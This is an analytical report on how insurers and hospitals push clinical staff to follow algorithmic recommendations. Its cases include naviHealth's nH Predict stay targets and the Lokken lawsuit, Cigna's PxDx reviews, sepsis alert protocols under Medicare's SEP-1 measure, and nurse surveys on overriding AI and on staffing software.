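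Their objections seem to have achieved little. A supervisor told them that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and advised them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could. A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had not known about these complaints and that it trains physician reviewers to read the whole file. If both accounts are accurate, the complaints went no further than the supervisor. Employees who hear that a physician reviewer may not be reading their notes have less reason to write them carefully.

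Former employees said that managers pushed back when they tried to extend a stay past the forecast date, and questioned whether staff who did so repeatedly needed retraining. They said this began after Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, took over naviHealth. However, at least one patient's payments had been stopped in line with a forecast before the takeover. In June 2019 nH Predict forecast that 85-year-old Frances Walter would need 16.6 days to recover from a shattered shoulder, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes said she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the forecast in asserting that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

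### One percent of 850 days

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman describe, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the forecast days in 2022 and lowered it to less than 1 percent for 2023. The target applied to each coordinator's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay for a total of 101 days.

Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days. The total is 850 days, and 1 percent of that is 8.5 days. One patient who needs nine days more than forecast is enough to exceed the whole allowance. The table shows other possibilities, assuming that all the other patients leave on time.

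| What happens | Total days | Difference from forecast | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient stays 9 days longer | 859 | +1.1% | Met | Missed |
| Two patients each stay 9 days longer | 868 | +2.1% | Met | Missed |
| Three patients each stay 9 days longer | 877 | +3.2% | Missed | Missed |
| One stays 9 days longer, and another returns to hospital 12 days early | 847 | −0.4% | Met | Met |

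The last row matters because the 2023 document counted short stays, including those that ended when a patient went back to hospital. If naviHealth added up all the days, a patient's return to hospital would have improved the coordinator's figures. Sending a patient home too soon would also have improved them, since the target limited only stays that were too long. The coordinator also had to choose when to disagree, because extra days for a stroke patient would leave fewer for someone with an infection.

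A coordinator who never influenced a discharge would still often miss such a target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and individual stays vary around them independently, with a standard deviation of 8 days. The total for 50 stays would then have a standard deviation of 8 × √50, or about 57 days, and the coordinator would exceed the allowance of 8.5 days about 44 percent of the time. Across 10,000 patients, the standard deviation would be 800 days and the allowance 1,700, so the chance of exceeding it would fall to about 2 percent.

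In its defence, naviHealth said the target was based on company-wide data. A 1 percent target could be a sensible check on forecasts for a whole company. But it was also among one coordinator's performance goals, and a staff presentation showed month by month how coordinators had done against it. For a single caseload, the figure mostly reflects luck and the coordinator's willingness to end stays on time.

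Patients' appeals also used up the allowance. One former coordinator said that a successful appeal might gain a patient three or four days before the next denial. Three such appeals would add at least nine days to the hypothetical caseload. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, said her supervisor told her that her number of appeals was too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. NaviHealth said it might ask patients about their reasons to identify unresolved problems. Lynch thought the questions had more to do with her performance. If she was right, the company was holding coordinators responsible for patients' challenges to its decisions.

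Coordinators also had little time to build a case for more days. One had 27 patients, and 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, 27 patients would get about an hour and a half each, and 40 would get one hour. In that time the coordinator had to collect records, attend meetings and speak to families.

### What is documented, alleged and denied

NaviHealth fired Lynch in spring 2023. She said it was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. It is therefore unclear whether the company would have fired her for long stays alone. Two other former coordinators, who spoke anonymously, also described pressure to follow the forecasts. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

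UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care and does not decide coverage, and that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria. It rejected as false the claim that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care, and said it considers many factors when evaluating staff. A spokesperson said that supervisors looked more closely at the reasons when staff missed a target, and that the company did not apply the target to individual patients.

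Patients and their families repeated the allegations about targets and discipline in the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph that contains them, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the target itself, which its spokesperson had discussed in 2023, or only the target's purpose and the threat of discipline.

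| Point | Evidence | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth set a target of less than 1 percent for 2023 | Internal documents that STAT obtained | Its spokesperson called the target one of several measures |
| Managers compared coordinators with the target | An internal presentation | Supervisors did not judge anyone on this measure alone |
| Staff faced discipline for exceeding forecasts | Former employees' accounts and the plaintiffs' allegations | Denied |
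| Physicians relied on forecasts to deny care | A medical director's citation of the forecast in Walter's case, former employees' accounts and the plaintiffs' allegations | Denied |

Other investigators have reached only cautious conclusions about pressure on staff. In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published a report based on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (Blumenthal, 2025), the report found that workers "may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations". The insurers had told the subcommittee that AI did not make final decisions about care.

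Even if the insurers are right about who makes final decisions, a target could still affect the outcome. A coordinator who would otherwise approve another five days herself might refer the case to a medical director if she is worried about missing her target. That physician may judge the case independently and have no financial reason to deny it, but the target has already influenced which cases he sees.

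The former coordinators' accounts also differ from UnitedHealth's description of the job. The company says that coordinators can approve a continued stay themselves, but Lynch and others said that most of their requests for more time were refused. They may have needed permission in practice, or they may have referred cases that they had the authority to approve. Their performance reviews and instructions from managers might show which.

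### What the Lokken case has opened

Those records are now part of the lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by an industry critic in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, Lokken was a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

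In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The court will not rule on whether the 1 percent target was good management.

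UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (9 March 2026). She ordered the company to produce documents dating back to November 2017 on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. She refused to order disclosure of all naviHealth employees' disciplinary records, and did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's data or source code.

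The starting date lets the plaintiffs compare how naviHealth managed staff before and after it began working for UnitedHealth in 2019. Elkins also noted that, according to the Senate report, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The rise alone can't show what nH Predict contributed, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software.

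The disciplinary records may also understate the pressure on staff. UnitedHealth Group told the court that personnel files do not include managers' notes, so the files may omit informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal. If a supervisor repeatedly asks a coordinator why her patients are still in the facility, she may learn to end stays on time without receiving a formal warning.

The court gave UnitedHealth until 20 May to produce the disciplinary records (Elkins, 2026, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*). The next day, it gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and set a date in December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). These dates may have changed, because the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October,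 allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and asked both sides to propose other new dates (Elkins, 2026, *Minute Entry*). The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed the amended answer on 4 September, and it has not decided whether the allegations about targets and discipline are true.

### What successful appeals can show

In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which gives figures on 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 about requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. These insurers had about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026).

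The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their healthcare providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those they reconsidered. NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they reviewed themselves, and other contractors denied 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that went to appeal.

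For every 10,000 requests, these overall rates imply 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Patients did not appeal the other 984 denials. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 percent (if all the unappealed denials were right) to 99 percent (if they were all wrong).

The 95 percent figure can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed, because appealed cases are not a random sample. If families and nursing homes appeal mainly when they have a strong case, the other denials would contain fewer errors. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the appeal may include medical records the reviewer never saw. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been denied necessary care, and that the high reversal rate raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

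Writers who quote a "90 percent error rate" for nH Predict make a similar mistake. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit and is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The newsletter adds that the errors are overwhelmingly denials of necessary care, but appeals could hardly reveal the opposite error, since patients don't appeal when an insurer pays for care they didn't need.

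The inspector general's figures also can't show how closely staff followed nH Predict's forecasts, because they cover whether patients could enter a facility, not how long they stayed. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews in May 2023, more than a year before the decisions in the data. Ross and Herman's sources said naviHealth had used the forecast to screen admissions but stopped in summer 2023.

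NaviHealth's staff denied an even higher share of requests for types of care where, according to UnitedHealth, they don't use nH Predict. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports from a companion study that the company denied 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. These patients and the coverage rules for them differ, but the figures show that high denial rates don't depend on the forecasting tool.

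Set procedures can limit staff as much as a model does. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that reviewers across all 19 insurers denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Until November 2023, naviHealth's written rules barred frontline reviewers from approving skilled care for most nursing-home residents. They had to send these requests to physicians, who usually refused them, according to a current and a former employee. NaviHealth disputed that account and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It then relaxed the rules, saying an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of the cases. Under the earlier rules, a frontline reviewer's willingness to disagree made little difference for these patients, because the reviewer could not approve the care.

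To measure adherence to the forecasts, researchers would need each patient's forecast, the coordinator's recommendation and the actual length of stay. They could check whether more patients left on the forecast date after naviHealth tightened its target in 2023, and whether patients were equally ill before and after the change. Clinicians who had not seen the forecasts could then review a sample of files and judge which forecasts had been too short. The coordinators' catch rate would be the share of these short forecasts that they managed to extend.

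### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A reviewer may also have the authority to disagree but spend too little time on a case to find a reason to. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large US insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 using a system called PxDx. *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, cites ProPublica's reporting that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and could deny claims in large batches without opening patients' files.

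At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working 40 hours a week for eight weeks. At the 1.2-second average, the doctors could have read no more than a small fraction of the files carefully. The average can't be used to work out how long any one doctor spent on any one claim, because signing off a batch takes roughly the same time however many claims it contains.

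Cigna disputes the description of its system. In a statement quoted by Medical Economics (2023), it said it uses technology to verify the codes on some of the most common procedures. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how and when it uses PxDx. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

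If PxDx only checks whether a billing code matches the coverage rules, a doctor who reads the file may rarely change the result. That could justify automating the check, but signing the result still isn't a medical review. A doctor who signs a batch of claims without reading the files can't catch a wrong code or a patient history that justifies an unusual test.

The California lawsuit over PxDx continues, although the court has dismissed some of the claims. In August 2026 the two sides asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

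### When agreeing raises the bill

NaviHealth's target favoured shorter stays, which save an insurer money. Targets can also reward staff for agreeing with recommendations that bring money in. Medicare pays private plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. The US Justice Department accused Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and hospitals, of increasing those payments by searching patients' past records for diagnoses it had not submitted to Medicare, then using prompts to urge doctors to add them to the notes of earlier visits. The department alleged that some patients did not have the conditions, and that in other cases the conditions had nothing to do with the visit.

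The department alleged that Kaiser set goals for individual doctors and facilities, linked bonuses to them and singled out those who added too few diagnoses. It also alleged that Kaiser ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors. In January 2026 Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle the case, without a court finding them liable.

If the allegations are accurate, some of Kaiser's doctors recognised the problem and reported it. But a target can lead even a reviewer who notices every error to let some through. Suppose a doctor receives 100 prompts, 30 of them wrong, and has to accept 90 to earn a bonus. To earn the bonus, she can reject at most 10 prompts, so she has to add at least 20 false diagnoses even if she identifies all 30 errors.

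## Alerts, protocols and rank in nursing

A hospital can get nurses to follow a model without paying them to do so. It can write a protocol, a fixed set of steps for staff to carry out when an alert appears, and record whether they carry them out. The alert may be only advice, but it can amount to an order when a senior colleague passes it on to a nurse.

### From a score to an order

Sepsis alerts use data from the patient's electronic record. Older systems apply fixed rules, often the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), such as an abnormal temperature, heart rate or breathing rate. Newer ones use a statistical model to calculate a risk score and send an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms.

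Hospitals differ in what they ask nurses to do after an alert. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a US health system's instructions for ward nurses, describes an alert that appears when the record shows at least two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction. At this stage the nurse only has to notify a doctor or other provider and document having done so.

Treatment can quickly follow an alert. Under the emergency department manual at Loma Linda University's medical centre in California, the alert calls for a physician to evaluate the patient. The physician can then use an order set, a ready-made group of orders that usually includes 1,500 mL of intravenous fluid. Staff also have three-hour and six-hour lists of further tests and checks, and some checks count only if staff document them.

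Some systems also record how staff respond to alerts. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes a ward where nurses had to acknowledge each alert on a handheld device, and the software time-stamped their response. Unacknowledged alerts triggered a reminder after 15 minutes and went to the senior nurse after 30. This protects patients whose nurse is busy elsewhere. But nurses press the same button whether they take an alert seriously or think it is worthless, and the time stamp doesn't show whether their judgment was right.

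Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was still listening to the ambulance report on a woman with failing kidneys when the sepsis alert flashed. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to take the woman to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start fluids. Hart had not yet examined her. When he found her dialysis catheter, he refused to give the fluids, which meant disobeying a senior colleague as well as questioning a score.

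Unlike the doctor who overheard them, Hart did not have the authority to order a different treatment. Nurses generally feel less safe raising problems than physicians do, as Nembhard and Edmondson found in intensive care units, and a nurse with less experience than Hart might have given the fluids.

The hospital said that it could not comment on a specific case, but that it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's expertise and judgment. The public account of the episode comes mostly from Hart. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, gives no date for it and lists the alert's developer as unknown. The written protocol may have contained an exception for dialysis patients that the charge nurse overlooked in a hurry. If so, the protocol was less at fault than the alert and a senior colleague's instruction, which left little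 time to read it.

### What Medicare pays hospitals to do

American hospitals have a financial reason to want staff to follow sepsis protocols. Medicare's SEP-1 measure tracks whether hospitals complete a set of treatment steps on time for patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services made SEP-1 part of a payment scheme from fiscal year 2026 (*FY 2024 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS) and Long-Term Care Hospital*, 2023). The scheme holds back 2 percent of participating hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their performance on several measures, including SEP-1.

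The 2 percent pool continues under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026). From fiscal year 2030, CMS will also count sepsis patients' readmissions when it calculates a separate penalty. That will give hospitals a reason to care about how patients do after treatment as well as whether staff completed the steps. Neither scheme pays or penalises individual nurses, so managers decide how much of the pressure to pass on to them.

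SEP-1 allows some clinicians to order less than its default volume of fluid if they document why. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), official training on the rules for the second half of 2024, gives the default as 30 mL per kilogram of body weight for patients with septic shock or an initial drop in blood pressure, or 2,250 mL for someone who weighs 75 kg. A physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant can order less if they document the volume and a reason, such as heart failure, renal failure or concern about fluid overload. In one training example, an order for 1,000 mL because of heart failure satisfies the measure.

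The measure therefore did not require anyone to give the full volume to a patient like Hart's. But only the prescriber's explanation counts for a reduced volume, so a bedside nurse's note about a dialysis catheter would not be enough. Sepsis Alliance's *Protect SEP-1* defends the measure on the grounds that providers merely have to document their reasoning. That takes a doctor very little time, but a nurse has to find the doctor first, possibly after a charge nurse has told her to start the fluids.

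The rules are stricter about giving no fluid at all. According to the training, this is acceptable if the patient refuses fluids or has an implanted heart pump, or if blood flow measurements show that fluid would not help. Hart's patient received dopamine without added fluid. If the patient did have septic shock and none of these exceptions applied, the doctor's decision might have counted against the hospital under these rules even if it was medically right.

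Good care can also fail the measure because of poor records. In another training example, an ambulance crew starts a litre of fluid for an 87-kg patient and the hospital gives two more litres, for a total above the default target of 2,610 mL. The correct answer is that staff did not completely infuse the target volume, apparently because the ambulance record has no rate or finishing time.

SEP-1 rewards hospitals for completing the treatment steps, regardless of whether nurses obey alerts. A hospital loses nothing under the measure when a nurse dismisses a false alarm, but it can lose money if she dismisses a real one and treatment starts late. Patients who turn out not to have sepsis fall outside the measure, so needless blood tests for them don't lower the hospital's score. Managers who watch only that score therefore have more reason to worry that nurses override too many alerts than too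 few.

### The case for protocols

Sepsis is easy to miss at first and can kill quickly. KevinMD's *Nurse-initiated protocols for sepsis* (2025), which argues for letting nurses start treatment by protocol, points out that fever, a fast heart rate and confusion can also come from influenza or heart failure. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites an estimate that mortality rises by about 8 percent with each hour's delay in treatment. If that is a relative increase, and 200 of 1,000 patients would die even without the delay, treating all 1,000 an hour later would lead to 16 more deaths.

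A protocol lets a nurse act before a doctor is free and gives patients the same care whether they arrive at four in the morning or at noon. It can also help nurses speak up to more senior staff. A junior nurse who would hesitate to tell an impatient doctor that a patient looks unwell can point to a rule the hospital has already approved.

Models may also detect patterns that a busy nurse would miss. In an interview, Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He says only the last reading would set off an alarm, whereas a model can connect the rise with nausea, a borderline fever and an old wound infection.

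Evidence that such alerts help patients varies in quality. Epic sells a widely used sepsis model. Its nursing director told Healthcare IT News that emergency patients at MetroHealth, a health system that used the model, got antibiotics almost an hour faster and lived longer (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*). Scientific American reports that later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that its second version performs better.

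A model called CONCERN has better evidence, from a randomised trial in 74 clinical units that found lower mortality, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. The model estimates a patient's risk from how nurses document care. Worried nurses check a patient more often and write notes such as "seems off", and the model turns that extra attention into a warning. Becker's Hospital Review reports that at Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston, a score of "at risk" prompts nurses to work out what is wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence for early warnings that call for judgment, but much weaker evidence about protocols that prescribe the treatment.

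### How many alerts staff should dismiss

Few figures exist on how often nurses override predictive sepsis alerts. The closest come from *Detecting sepsis*, which compared a screen based on SIRS criteria with the suspicions of nurses and of doctors or other senior clinicians. About a third of screens met the criteria, and in almost two-thirds of those, staff did not think infection was the cause. Nurses also suspected infection earlier in patients who later went to intensive care, so their judgment seems to have added something. But the study recorded what staff suspected, which may differ from what they did, and the screen used fixed rules instead of a predictive model.

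Nurses can be right to dismiss most alerts. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on the records of 17,441 hospital stays. The model would have flagged 3,532 patients, of whom 388 had sepsis, so a nurse with perfect judgment would have dismissed the alerts for 89 percent of the flagged patients. In an older study, *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, 355 of 795 flagged patients had sepsis, so the correct dismissal rate was 55 percent.

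If staff had dismissed the alerts for 80 percent of flagged patients on both the ward and in the emergency department, ward staff could still have treated every flagged patient who had sepsis. Emergency department staff would have acted on alerts for only 159 patients and missed at least 196 with sepsis.

Even an alert that is usually wrong can be worth following if the next step is harmless enough. In the earlier blood-test example, a nurse should skip the test only if she was more than 90 percent sure the alert was false. The ward model's alerts were wrong 89 percent of the time, just under that threshold, so a nurse who knew nothing else about the patient should still do the test. In practice, she usually knows much more. Some patients who were flagged but did not have sepsis still had real problems. About 29 percent of flagged patients had a sepsis-related test, treatment or outcome within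 48 hours, such as a transfer to intensive care.

False alarms also take time that other patients need. The ward model flagged about nine patients for each one with sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, nurses would spend about an hour and a half checking patients for every case the model found. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. He said this pulled nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said that its care teams still make the decisions and that it tests the systems rigorously.

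Nurses are more likely to dismiss poorly designed alerts. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15 percent of sepsis alerts in paediatric intensive care, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Many alerts arrived after staff had recognised severe sepsis, and they kept coming unless the nurse completed a form exactly as designed. The hospital's researchers warned that nurses might start to close or skip alerts they should read.

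Staff also have to notice patients whom the model misses. The ward model sent no alert for 169 of the 557 patients with sepsis. In the magazine of the union National Nurses United, a nurse complained of sending patients to intensive care when the sepsis warning "never went off". A nurse who worries about a patient without an alert has nothing to override, but may find it harder to get a doctor's attention.

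### What nurses report about overriding

The best-known surveys of nurses and AI come from National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in members' workplaces, though it accepts that AI could help them. Its members may therefore be more critical of AI than other nurses, and members who have had a bad experience with AI may be more likely to respond to the surveys.

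In a union survey of 1,042 registered nurses that the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. The union asked those nurses whether they could override the AI. The numbers in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages.

| Answer | Share of nurses who had such a prompt | Number of nurses | Share of all respondents |
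|---|---|---|---|
| Could override | 17% | 43 | 4% |
| Could not override | 31% | 78 | 7% |
| Needed a physician's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 | 8% |
| Remainder | 18% | 45 | 4% |

The 31 percent is thus about 78 people, and it doesn't mean that almost a third of nurses can't override AI. The answers also reflect what nurses believed about the rules. Melissa Beebe drew blood from a leukaemia patient because she thought she had to, while her hospital said the protocol was only a recommendation. She might have answered that she needed permission. A nurse with that mistaken belief still complies, so the survey is better evidence of how free nurses feel than of hospital policy.

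More than 2,300 members answered National Nurses United's next survey, between 18 January and 4 March 2024. According to the union's press release, half said their employer used software to measure how ill patients were and predict how much nursing they would need. Of that half, 69 percent, or about 35 percent of all respondents, said their own assessments didn't match the software's. Some news reports wrongly apply the 69 percent to everyone surveyed. When it published the results, the union called for an immediate pause on AI in health care.

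In hospitals that used scores to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent of respondents said they could not modify the score. Where devices assessed pain or wounds from images and sound, 29 percent could not change the result. A hospital may have good reason to lock a score, because if a nurse could replace it with her own, the hospital would lose the evidence that she and the model had disagreed, as the European bank did when its loan officers changed applicants' debts. Keeping the original score and letting her record a different judgment beside it would be better. The survey can't show how many of the hospitals with locked scores did that, or how many let nurses act on their own judgment anyway.

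Black Book Research, a survey company, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026) reports that 38 percent felt safe overriding AI and 33 percent were less willing than before to report a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Even if the nurses were a random sample, the 38 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The other 62 percent may include nurses who were unsure or had never wanted to override AI. The nurses judged for themselves whether their willingness to report had changed, so the poll can't establish that AI reduced reporting.

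The survey's findings on work and monitoring suggest some reasons for caution. Fifty-seven percent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 56 percent said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context, and 51 percent said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. A nurse in that position has to do more work to disagree, and may expect the disagreement to come up in her performance review.

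Nurses who dislike a rule about overrides may still want AI. In *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, a survey report by the consultancy McKinsey, 64 percent of nurses wanted more AI tools in their work. For example, a nurse might want software to write her notes but be afraid to ignore a sepsis alert.

The surveys show that some nurses believe they can't override AI even when they think it is wrong. They can't show how common this is among American nurses, whether the nurses were right about their patients, or whether hospitals disciplined anyone. They also miss nurses who trust the model too much to notice a problem. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan and is a vice president of the union, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

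### Why nurses dismiss alerts but fear to override them

Nurses can dismiss most alerts and still be afraid to override the important ones, because closing a pop-up takes a second and often goes unnoticed, while refusing an order means arguing with someone senior.

| What the nurse does | What it takes | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Closes an alert after a glance at the patient | A click | Perhaps nobody, unless someone reviews the log |
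| Decides that the signs have another cause | An entry in the record | Whoever reads the record |
| Asks a doctor to change the protocol's treatment | Finding the doctor and explaining | The doctor and perhaps the charge nurse |
| Refuses a charge nurse's instruction | Open disagreement | Everyone nearby |

Suppose a nurse receives 100 alerts in a month. She closes 85 of them because the patients are plainly well or already under treatment, and the other 15 lead to a protocol. In three of those 15 cases she thinks the treatment is wrong for the patient, but she objects in only one and complies in the other two. The hospital's log shows that she dismissed 85 percent of alerts, which might worry a manager who thinks nurses ignore the system, yet she complied in most of the cases where she had a serious objection.

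Fear can lead nurses to avoid more alerts. In the Black Book poll, 49 percent said they used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52 percent said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. For example, a nurse who expects trouble if she dismisses an alert could wait to enter a fast heart rate until it has settled, so that no alert appears. She then has nothing to override, and the hospital has no record of disagreement. If the patient has sepsis, the delay could be dangerous.

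Becker's also reports clinicians' warning that nurses who face penalties for overriding AI will come to rely on it more heavily. A hospital that responds to a high dismissal rate by disciplining nurses could therefore lead them to follow more wrong recommendations when managers can see what they do, and to hide more of their doubts.

### Call times and scores at Kaiser

Employers can measure almost everything telephone advice nurses do. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former advice nurses said that nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time counted towards a monthly score. They also said they worked from a script and were limited to two or three pieces of advice per call.

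Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal patient until the police arrived, knowing that the call would affect her average call time for weeks. A nurse who has to average 15 minutes per call would need to finish nine other calls in ten minutes each to make up for one 60-minute call. Nurses said that calls with an interpreter often took half an hour or more, so helping patients who need more explanation could also raise a nurse's average.

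Sanchez had attended meetings where managers found that a colleague had done everything right except keep the call under 15 minutes. She had not seen Kaiser fire anyone for exceeding that limit. Another nurse, who spoke anonymously, said she had cut short comforting a woman with terminal cancer because she feared a reprimand.

Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, described something closer to an adherence target. She had seen nurses scored lower for departing from the software's recommendation based on their professional opinion, or for making an appointment without consulting a doctor. Managers had also lowered her score for repeating advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. In such a system, overriding the software could count against a nurse twice, for the departure itself and for the extra minutes spent explaining different advice to the patient.

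Kaiser denied using average call time to assess performance or enforcing limits on calls, and said its contact-centre tools support quality assurance and have human oversight. This contradicts the nurses on call length but doesn't specifically address Vue's account of scores for departing from software. Both sides could be describing the same meetings if managers ask about long calls informally, without a company-wide target.

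There is even less evidence about patients. In 2024 reporters asked a California regulator for complaints against Kaiser about call times, and the records contained none. But patients may not know that a nurse hurried them, and the nurses rarely learn what happened after the call. Kaiser could settle much of the dispute by releasing the scoring rules and a sample of evaluations with patients' details removed. Without them, seven nurses' accounts are reasonable grounds for an inquiry but can't show how Kaiser treats its roughly 1,000 unionised call-centre nurses as a whole.

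### When nobody knows who can override

Some nurses say they can't find anyone with the authority to change a recommendation. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report by Wells and Park (2026) for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the software that put her on a shift she had asked not to work. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

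Wells and Park's evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, according to the newspaper El Financiero. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are. Wells defends the method by saying that there is little independent research on the tools. A small study can reveal a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

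HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, uses a tool called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals to forecast staffing needs 30 days ahead and assign shifts. It developed the tool with the data firm Palantir. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedule. A team in Nashville controlled it, and staff could reach that team only through the app. Other nurses described six shifts in a row and an intensive care shift that the software had left badly understaffed.

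HCA replied that nursing leaders at each hospital can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, and that staff get 98 percent of their shift preferences. It also objected that the views of 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to judge the software. The views of so few people can't establish how common the problems are. But serious failures could still occur on particular wards when the company-wide average is 98 percent, and HCA's reply doesn't show that nurses like Luke know whom to ask for an override, or that local leaders often use that power.

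HCA's records could show how often local leaders changed a schedule, how long each change took and how many requests from nurses went unanswered. If leaders at Luke's hospital had made hundreds of changes, he was probably mistaken about their authority. Finding no changes would not prove him right, because the leaders might have had no reason to make any, or might have believed, as he did, that only Nashville could change a schedule.

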